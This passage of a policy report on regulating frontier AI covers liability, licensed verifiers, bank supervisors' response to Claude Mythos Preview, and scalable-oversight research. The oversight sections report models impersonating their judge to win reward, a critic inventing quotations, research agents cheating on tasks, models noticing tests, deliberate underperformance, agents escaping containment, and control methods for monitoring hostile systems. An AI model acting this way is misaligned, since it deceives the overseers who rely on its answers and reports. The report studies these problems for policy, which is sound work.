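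AI products will carry both kinds of risk. Wrong medical advice and biased lending happen often enough for a regulator to count them in a trial. An AI escaping its test environment or helping someone build a biological weapon is more like an aircraft failure, because officials would have to judge the developer's argument that it will not happen. They would be worse off than the FAA, which can check such an argument against well-understood physics.

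AI models also change faster than drugs or aircraft. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says developers adjust their models almost weekly. At that rate, the version tested in a six-month trial would be many updates old by the end, unless the regulator froze the version in use or agreed in advance which changes needed a new trial.

### Rules on how a firm manages its risks

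*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rules. The first requires a firm to find its own hazards, write a plan for them and follow it. The second prescribes a technology, and the third limits a result, such as the amount of pollution. Coglianese and Lazer think limits on results are best when officials can measure the results. When officials can't, they can prescribe one technology for all the firms if the firms are much alike. Required plans make most sense when results are hard to measure and the firms differ too much for one technology to suit them.

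Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to write their own food safety plans. Each plant identifies the points where bacteria could survive, sets limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keeps records. Government inspectors check the plan and the records, and they also test meat for salmonella. There is some evidence that requiring firms to write such plans works in other industries. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that factories in states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals cut their releases more than factories in other states.

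The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same method, in which each developer writes its own safety framework. Hadfield thinks this method suits food better than AI, because people understand the risks of food. A meat inspector knows roughly what temperature kills salmonella and can recognise a plan that sets the limit too low. Nobody knows how much testing would show that a model will not deceive its users. Developers therefore end up deciding how much risk the public should bear, with little say from elected governments.

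Under this method, officials must check that the firm follows its plan, which takes only ordinary auditing skills. They must also recognise when a plan leaves out an important hazard, which is harder, as Boeing's safety analysis shows. That analysis could look complete to anyone who had not heard about the ten seconds in the simulator.

### Liability after harm

Courts can make a company pay for an injury even if no official understood the product beforehand, as long as they can trace the injury to the product.

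Ball accepts that American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, will be useful when people and businesses cause harm with AI, but he doubts that it can govern frontier development. Most cases are settled or dismissed, so few produce a ruling that other companies can follow. By common estimates, victims receive about half of the money in tort cases, compared with 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, tort law was so unpredictable that some makers of vaccines and aircraft could not afford insurance.

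Ball mainly objects to holding AI developers liable when customers misuse their products. The victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company. A power company is liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the current. He thinks AI developers should have similar protection, because almost any human act could be a foreseeable misuse of a machine with human-level intelligence. Wang and colleagues had almost the opposite worry, that developers might escape liability because they could not foresee most uses. Courts have not settled which view is right.

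Ball would keep liability where a developer's own model escapes during testing and harms outsiders. He wrote this a year before the breaches of 2026, and it fits them well, because a court would only have to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care to contain its agents. Juries would have no expertise in containment, though they could hear from experts on both sides. A larger obstacle is that victims have to know they were harmed and by whom. The Australian government learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, after 83 days.

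### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments regulate AI developers through private companies. In Hadfield's latest account, a "regulatory market" works as follows:

1. The government decides on an outcome. One example is that a model must not make it easier for a group other than a state to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do.
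2. It licenses several independent verifiers, which turn that outcome into tests and requirements.
3. Each developer must hire one of them and meet its requirements, or pay a penalty.
4. The government checks whether the verifiers' methods achieve the outcome, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

Someone has to invent better ways of testing AI, and the main attraction of verifiers that compete for customers is that they could raise private money to do it. The government would also have fewer verifiers than developers to oversee, and it could require verifiers to hand over any data as a condition of their licence. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the SEC, is a partial precedent. But it has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of judging its results.

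Ball proposes a voluntary version. A developer that passed a yearly audit by a licensed body could not be sued in tort when customers misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Participation would depend on how much developers feared such lawsuits, and victims of misuse would lose a possible source of compensation. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire a verifier.

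Under both proposals, developers could shop for a lenient verifier. Hadfield answers that a verifier that lost its licence would lose its whole business. Ball adds that the developers it had certified would also lose their legal protection, so a careful company would avoid a lax verifier. Governments might be reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, especially if one verifier served most of the industry. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four firms were left to audit most large companies, and three years later prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, without a trial.

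Hadfield acknowledges that the system depends on the government's ability to regulate the verifiers. She thinks this is easier than regulating developers, because officials can evaluate results without knowing the best way to achieve them. That is true of frequent events, such as crashes of driverless cars, but much less true of catastrophes. If good verifiers keep the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and bad ones let it rise to 1%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% with the good verifiers and 90% with the bad ones. A government would probably see no catastrophes under either, so it would have to judge the verifiers' tests instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped not to need.

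### How much AI expertise regulators have

Public figures on how many AI specialists sector regulators employ are scarce. Most of the evidence concerns money, vacancies and gaps in legal powers.

Britain relies on its sector regulators but has spent more on central testing. It gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of Ada Lovelace Institute research. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve the AI skills of all its regulators. Split equally among the 13 regulators Computer Weekly counted, each would get less than £800,000. A parliamentary committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient. Mondaq noted at the time that even Ofcom, the communications regulator, which employs AI experts, had published a fairly generic AI plan.

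Later evidence suggests the problem persists. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported in March 2025 that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. That figure covers government departments, but regulators compete for the same people. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for waiting to see how AI would affect finance.

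In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the oversight of AI in finance. It found that the regulator of credit unions had only limited guidance on the risks of AI models. The regulator also had no power to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions, and the office asked Congress to consider granting it. The FDA lost staff that year. In February the administration dismissed some medical device reviewers, including people who worked on AI, and then asked several to return. In March the health department announced 3,500 further job cuts at the agency, though it said reviewers and inspectors would be exempt.

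Two people from the company Norm Ai argue in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* that agencies need far more engineers working beside their lawyers. They also want agencies to use AI in their own work, which might benefit their company, but the audits also suggest that agencies need more engineers.

The widest survey, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, covered 130 financial authorities and several hundred companies. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) says that only two in ten authorities reported advanced use of AI, less than half the rate in the industry. Only 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years. The lack of data is more worrying than the low use, because an authority could regulate AI well without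 using much of it.

### Bank supervisors and Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software during internal tests, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had similar tools.

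The same day, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, by a Cornell Law School student in Notice & Comment, says the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The banks therefore could not be sure what the warning obliged them to do.

Supervisors elsewhere also acted quickly. Canada's banking regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs in April, according to documents released under an access-to-information law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda for its industry meetings (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks*). Supervisors at the European Central Bank first gathered information and prepared questions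 about banks' readiness, a source told Reuters (CNA, *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*). By 29 May they had told banks to repair their technology faster, while American regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

The supervisors did not need to understand the model to do any of this. Banks should fix security flaws quickly no matter who finds them, and checking that they do is ordinary supervision. But the supervisors depended on Anthropic for the warning, and the company chose who could use the model. According to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve went without access for at least three months after it warned the banks. JPMorgan had access during that time.

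Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute had tested the model. Ministers could therefore tell businesses, in a letter quoted by CNA, that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had tested before. A hub can offer sector regulators this kind of assessment, though the institute had no legal right to the access it used.

Bank supervisors also could not have ordered Anthropic to hold the model back, so the delay depended on the company's cooperation. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to wait until officials "have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*.

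### What the courts allow agencies to decide

A regulator with enough expertise may still lack legal authority to act on it. For 40 years, American courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. For example, if the FDA decided that a general-purpose chatbot was a medical device, a court could reject the agency's reading of the law, even a reasonable one, if it thought another reading was better.

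Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues that the ruling came at the worst time, because judges know less about AI than agencies do. It adds that an earlier ruling, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. Regulation of frontier AI could easily count as such a question.

Early evidence suggests a moderate effect. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, compared with more than 70% in earlier studies of *Chevron* cases. The table shows how the results varied with the court's reading of the statute.

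| What the court decided | Cases | Agency won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had already settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute was ambiguous and gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The statute was ambiguous and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

With so few cases, the overall figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the mix of subjects may differ from that in the older studies. Goodwin and Holm work for a group that favours regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, on the opposite side, accepts that agencies' win rate has fallen and welcomes the change in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026). But a Justice Department lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that agencies' win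 rates had been fairly consistent.

*Deference Realities* (2026) gives a reason to expect little change. It used language models to classify the outcomes of about 500,000 published federal cases from 1875 to 2020. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the official rule was more deferential. Busy judges may accept an agency's view whatever the rule says. The article acknowledges, however, that agencies may attempt bolder readings of the law when they expect deference, which would hide a real effect.

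The ruling concerns the meaning of statutes, so it leaves agencies more room on technical questions such as whether a trial was large enough. It matters most to sector regulators that try to stretch old laws to cover new AI. The 89% win rate suggests that Congress could help by stating explicitly that an agency may decide which AI systems a law covers. An agency could still lose, since courts may have found discretion mainly where the agency already had a strong case.

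British courts usually respect a regulator's expert judgement, but Mondaq warns that they may not when the regulator has little experience of the technology.

### What a sector regulator can do without the developer

A sector regulator can use all these methods on the companies it already oversees. To use them on the developer of a general-purpose model, someone needs access to that company.

| Method | What a sector regulator can do alone | What requires access to the developer |
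|---|---|---|
| Proof before sale | Refuse a medical or financial product until trials show that it works | Test the model for abilities that the product does not expose |
| Delegated inspection | Authorise staff at the product's maker | Authorise staff who see how the model was trained |
| Management rules | Require hospitals and banks to plan for failures of AI | Require the developer to contain its agents and protect its model files |
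| Liability | Report its findings on a product, which victims can use in court | Obtain records that show whether the developer was careless |
| Licensed verifiers | License auditors for products in its field | Let auditors examine models that the developer has not released |

An outsider can learn only a limited amount about a chatbot by sending it questions. Hadfield gives the example of testing whether a chatbot would encourage a user to harm himself. The tester can see the answers, but not how often real users ask such questions, which filters the developer has added, or whether the developer later changes the model. Inspectors at the developer could find out all of this.

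Hadfield proposes a registry that would give the government part of that access. Developers would tell the government confidentially how they had trained their most advanced models, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, so a bank supervisor or hospital inspector could help enforce the rule by checking what the firms they oversee had bought. Officials could suspend a model's registration if they discovered a serious danger. But the duty to register would apply to developers that want to deploy a model in the country, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

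## Whether people can check AI that outperforms them

Trials, inspections and licensed verifiers all need someone who can tell good evidence from bad. If AI became so capable that nobody could, a central agency would fail along with the sector regulators. Every position in the dispute therefore depends on how far people can check work they could not have done themselves.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

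Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 might try 23 prime numbers to find that 83 works, but anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. This difference in effort grows with the size of the number. Websites protect messages with numbers so long that no existing computer could find their factors in a useful time, although a phone could check the factors instantly.

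A person can therefore check some of the work of a system far more capable than he is. But the example is favourable because it involves a claim that something exists, and claims that something does not exist are usually harder to check. If an AI reports a security flaw in a hospital's software, an engineer can try to exploit it and see whether that works. If the AI reports no flaws, he has to search for them himself and may miss some. Many of the claims that matter most to regulators are claims of absence, for example that a drug has no serious side effects or that a model will not attack outside computers.

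Fields also differ in how people can settle a disagreement about an answer. The table lists the ways of checking from easiest to hardest.

| Way of checking | Example | What the checker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A theorem, or a guarantee that a program never does a certain thing | A correct formal statement of the claim | The statement may not capture what people wanted |
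| Quick physical test | The strength of a weld, the capacity of a battery | An instrument and a few hours or days | It covers only the conditions tested |
| Slow trial | A cancer drug, a teaching method | Many people, a comparison group and often years | It misses rare and late harms |
| Judgement without a clear test | Whether a merger will harm competition, or whether an AI will stay honest | A judge whom nobody can mislead | A persuasive answer can beat a correct one |

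In most sectors, some claims are easier to check than others. A medical regulator can find out within days whether a tablet contains the stated dose, but may need years to learn whether the drug helps patients live longer. Superhuman AI could also make some claims easier to check, because a system that wrote proofs easily could prove claims about software that engineers now have to argue about.

### The mathematics releases of 2026

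On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

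Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or machine writes out the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

In August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results with complete Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains that Lean authors mark an unproven step with the word "sorry", and that the published files contained none. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the Italian technology company noze, points out that a reader who wants to trust the results can check the formal statements of the theorems instead of 249 pages of mathematics.

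An expert still needs to check those statements. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, the formal version may be true only on a technicality. For example, a theorem about every number that is both even and odd is true because there are no such numbers. The AI could also add an unjustified assumption or use code that interferes with the checking. An expert in Lean can look for these problems much faster than a mathematician could follow the proof.

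The October release is harder to assess because some of its results have no Lean version. OpenAI acknowledged that these could contain errors and promised to correct any. Mathematicians have to read such proofs line by line, and reviewing a major result takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At one week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to review all 722. OpenAI had already conceded in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), its attempts at ten research problems, that correctness is hard to establish at this level without expert review.

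Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but did not disclose the model's name or the prompts, according to International Business Times. Those omissions hardly affect confidence in a theorem with a sound Lean proof, but they matter more for the other manuscripts because reviewers have less information to help them guess where the errors are.

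Regulators could use formal proof where they can state exactly what a product must never do. The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein, might have to prove that its software never exceeds a set dose. Officials would not need to understand the proof, but they would need to know what dose is safe. The proof would not protect a patient whose nurse typed in the wrong weight.

### Debate between AI systems

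Most regulatory questions cannot be expressed as formal statements to prove, so researchers have looked for ways to help a weak judge decide whether a stronger system is right. This field is called scalable oversight. In a 2018 proposal, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If one debater makes a false argument, the other can point to the exact step that fails, so the judge has to check only that step rather than the whole argument.

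Using debate between AI systems to check their answers has some mathematical support. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle a class of questions (known as PSPACE) that is thought to be far larger than what the judge could settle alone. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and early experiments had mixed results. In a study published in 2024, weaker models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

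The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition, consultancy, a judge questioned a single AI expert that argued for one answer, which might be wrong. The human study had 507 participants across all conditions.

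| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. People began near or below that because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. It is encouraging that debate helped them when a lone expert did not. But people who read a debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, an error rate too high for a regulator approving medicines. Participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were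 that confident. Results for AI judges varied so much that a regulator could not assume debate would help a particular model. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a reason for this variation. In their version, one model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic model agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which counts right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings the judge approved fewer wrong solutions.

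In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less of its own checking after hearing from a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Debate helped even when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. In one of the successful pairings, the debating model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles alone, and its judge only 12.5%. Those puzzles suit debate because a critic can point to a square that breaks the pattern and the judge can check it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all of them involved problems with an answer key.

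### What happens when a model trains against its judge

A regulator's test also affects the companies that want to pass it. Developers train many of their models by rewarding answers that another AI approves, and the model can learn to please the judge without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one model to convince a weaker, fixed judge.

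Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. Training the model to also act as its own critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a weak judge instead of the answer key.

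The critic also tried to fool the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured long answers, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning, the first model fooled it sooner, and the critic invented quotations. Letting the first model reply in an extra round made up for most of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless someone restricts them. They also expect debate to be harder in fields without checkable answers, where regulators would need it most.

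### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight deteriorates. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it, and they rated both sides with the Elo system used in chess. If the deceiver's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

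1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. At a difference of 400 points it is about 9%, and at 800 it is 1%.

One remedy is a chain in which people check a slightly stronger AI, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Every check has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the people, and deceiving is harder than detecting, so that a checker catches a system of its own ability ten times in eleven. The table applies the formula to chains with equal steps.

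| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding links to the chain helps at first because each checker faces a smaller gap, but eventually the added chances of failure outweigh this benefit. Engels and colleagues calculated that at a gap of 400 points in general ability, a chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a party game about finding a hidden killer, 10.0% in finding sabotage in computer code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. Results from simple games with 2025 models are weak evidence of the exact odds for superhuman AI, but the differences between games suggest that the form of the check matters a great deal. Even the highest of these rates would be far too low where the harm could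 not be undone.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In another line of experiments, a weak model trains a strong one, as a stand-in for people training a system that surpasses them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, found that the strong model often outperformed its teacher. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. An improved method closed nearly 80% of the gap, but results were poor when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

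Researchers measure success with the formula

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. A student can beat its teacher because it already knows things the teacher does not, and the teacher's answers, even with errors, show it which task to do.

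In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two of the company's researchers spent seven days improving known methods for this kind of training on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics but only 47% on coding, and when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no significant improvement.

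Some of the AI agents doing the research also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to evaluate and read off the result. Anthropic's staff still understood what the agents were doing, so they caught these tricks and disqualified the entries, but the company warned that this understanding might not last.

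Wide gaps are a problem in weak-to-strong training too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student were the same size than when the student was more than four times larger. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which adding more of the weak teacher's answers eventually eliminated the student's advantage, apparently because the student had begun to copy the teacher's errors. A government that wanted people to supervise superhuman AI this way could not compare the result with an AI trained on correct answers, because nobody would have those answers.

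### When the tests run out

Officials can use these methods sensibly only if they know roughly how capable a system is, and the tests that measure this have become less reliable as AI has improved. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. In March 2026 METR noted that none takes more than 30 hours, and that other reasonable ways of analysing the same results would lower the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing a 40-hour task takes an expert a week.

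Errors in a test also matter more as models improve. Suppose 50 questions in a test of 1,000 have a wrong answer key. They account for one in ten of the failures of a model that fails 500 questions, but five in six of the failures of a model that fails 60. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In about a third of the 138, the tests required specific details in how the solution was written, so they rejected programs that worked.

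OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, are broken, and warns that such flaws can mislead decisions about safety. Epoch AI, a research group, has also corrected errors in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so even a test without errors may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

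Medical regulators would have the same problem if they kept judging software against specialists' verdicts, as in the retinopathy trial, after the software had surpassed the specialists. Companies would then learn to reproduce the specialists' mistakes.

### Regulators that use AI to check AI

Officials could use AI to make up for a shortage of expertise. A banking supervisor might use a model to read a million loan decisions, or an inspector might use one to search a developer's records for signs that an agent had left its test environment. The model could read far more than human staff could. This approach relies on the model being capable enough, reporting honestly, and not overlooking the same problems as the system it examines.

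The last assumption, that checkers' errors are unrelated, is the easiest to overlook. If each of two checkers misses 20% of dangerous flaws and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If they fail on the same flaws, they still miss 20%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises this concern, and Carro and colleagues found evidence for it when panels of AI judges discussed a debate. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% correct through discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate. In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up their view more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Few companies make highly capable models, so a regulator would probably have to buy its checker from a company it regulated or from a competitor of that company.

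Honesty is harder to establish. A regulator could check a stronger model with an older, weaker one that it has reason to trust, and researchers have designed such "control" methods to work even if the stronger system tries to defeat them. Some of these techniques now monitor running AI agents. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated a complete argument that control makes a powerful and possibly hostile system safe to deploy. There is also no documented case of a frontier developer using debate or similar protocols in production. Regulators would be adopting methods that the best-equipped companies have not publicly shown to work outside experiments.

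Experience inside government is limited and mostly concerns routine work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. The following month CNN reported that employees had found it citing nonexistent studies. The staff could catch those errors by looking for the studies, but they would have had more trouble if Elsa had read real studies and weighed them wrongly. An official who acted on the verdict of an AI checker whose reasoning he could not follow would also come close to letting a machine hold the office, which Rost rejects.

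Officials can reduce how much they have to trust an AI checker by asking it for evidence that a person can test. If the checker finds that a model will help with a cyberattack, for example, it can supply the request that produces the help, and a person can try it. Officials would then have to trust the checker only when it found nothing, so a clean report should not be enough for approval where a mistake could be catastrophic.

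### What sector regulators could still police by outcomes

A sector regulator needs none of this if it can count the harm directly. Suppose a certain kind of accident normally happens 12 times in some period, and a new AI system doubles the rate. A regulator that investigates whenever it counts 19 or more accidents in that period will investigate about 4% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and will catch the doubling about 87% of the time. The length of the period depends on how common the accident is. If there are normally 1,000 a year, it is four or five days. If there are ten a year, it is more than 14 months, and if there is one every 50 years, it is 600 years.

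Regulators can judge driverless cars by their results, because crashes that injure people are common, and police and insurers record them without relying on the company that made the software. A regulator could therefore govern a driverless car even if it drove better than any person and nobody understood how. Regulators could also judge AI by its results in emergency medicine and anaesthesia, where patients recover or die within days, and in banking and electricity supply, where they could count failed payments and power cuts. Discrimination in hiring and lending is nearly as easy to police if the agency decides in advance which comparisons are fair.

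Treatment for chronic illness is harder to check, because the harm may take years to appear. A regulator could still judge a new system by outcomes if it capped the number of patients until the results were in and kept the maker from changing the system in the meantime. Lending has a similar delay, since bad loans may look sound until a recession. A bank supervisor that waited for losses would learn about a fault in a widely used model at the same time as everyone else.

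Regulators could not rely on outcomes alone in aviation or nuclear power, where accidents are too rare. Nor could they do so in law, education and policy advice, where people often disagree about what a good result would have been. Counting failures would be of little use against an agent that escaped its developer or a model that helped someone make a pathogen, because a regulator cannot wait for 12 such events. All of these methods also need records that the AI cannot alter. If a hospital let the same system treat patients and record how they fared, it would have no independent count of the system's mistakes.

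## Whether a general AI law can reach the right systems and keep up

A law on AI developers could apply before any agent escaped, but it has to state in advance which developers or models it covers. Critics of cross-cutting regulation doubt that lawmakers can define this coverage well, and they expect a definition that suits this year's systems to be outdated within two or three years.

### How each kind of threshold goes wrong

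Most laws on frontier AI start from a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same figure.

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for these definitions. The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, before any model on the market had used that much compute. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Lawmakers meant the threshold to cover a handful of models, but Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

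LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for how dangerous it is. Developers can also keep their models just below any compute threshold that lawmakers set.

A capability threshold removes one of those steps. Biden's order included one for models that could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. But such a rule depends on tests, which have become less reliable, and on developers, which have a reason not to look thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

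California's legislature tried to avoid this problem in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered any model that was either trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition would have kept the law up to date as training became more efficient, although the benchmarks would have needed regular replacement. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that condition with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. Since computing gets cheaper every year, the cost requirement would gradually have exempted large models.

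Company-size thresholds also have gaps. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Like the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, this threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells very little.

The table applies one threshold of each kind to four imaginary models.

| Model | More than 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous ability found in tests | Developer's revenue of $500 million or more |
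|---|---|---|---|
| A large company's model, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, with no dangerous abilities | Covered needlessly | Not covered | Covered needlessly |
| A start-up's small model that can help someone make a pathogen | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| A large company's dangerous model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that does badly in tests on purpose | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A dangerous model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by a state laboratory with no sales | Covered | Covered if officials can test it | Missed |

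A law that applied to any model meeting at least one condition would cover all three dangerous models and the harmless one. Lawmakers have mostly regulated only developers that meet several conditions at once. This keeps down the number of companies with duties, but a dangerous model is left out if it fails any one of the conditions.

### When the same ability takes less compute

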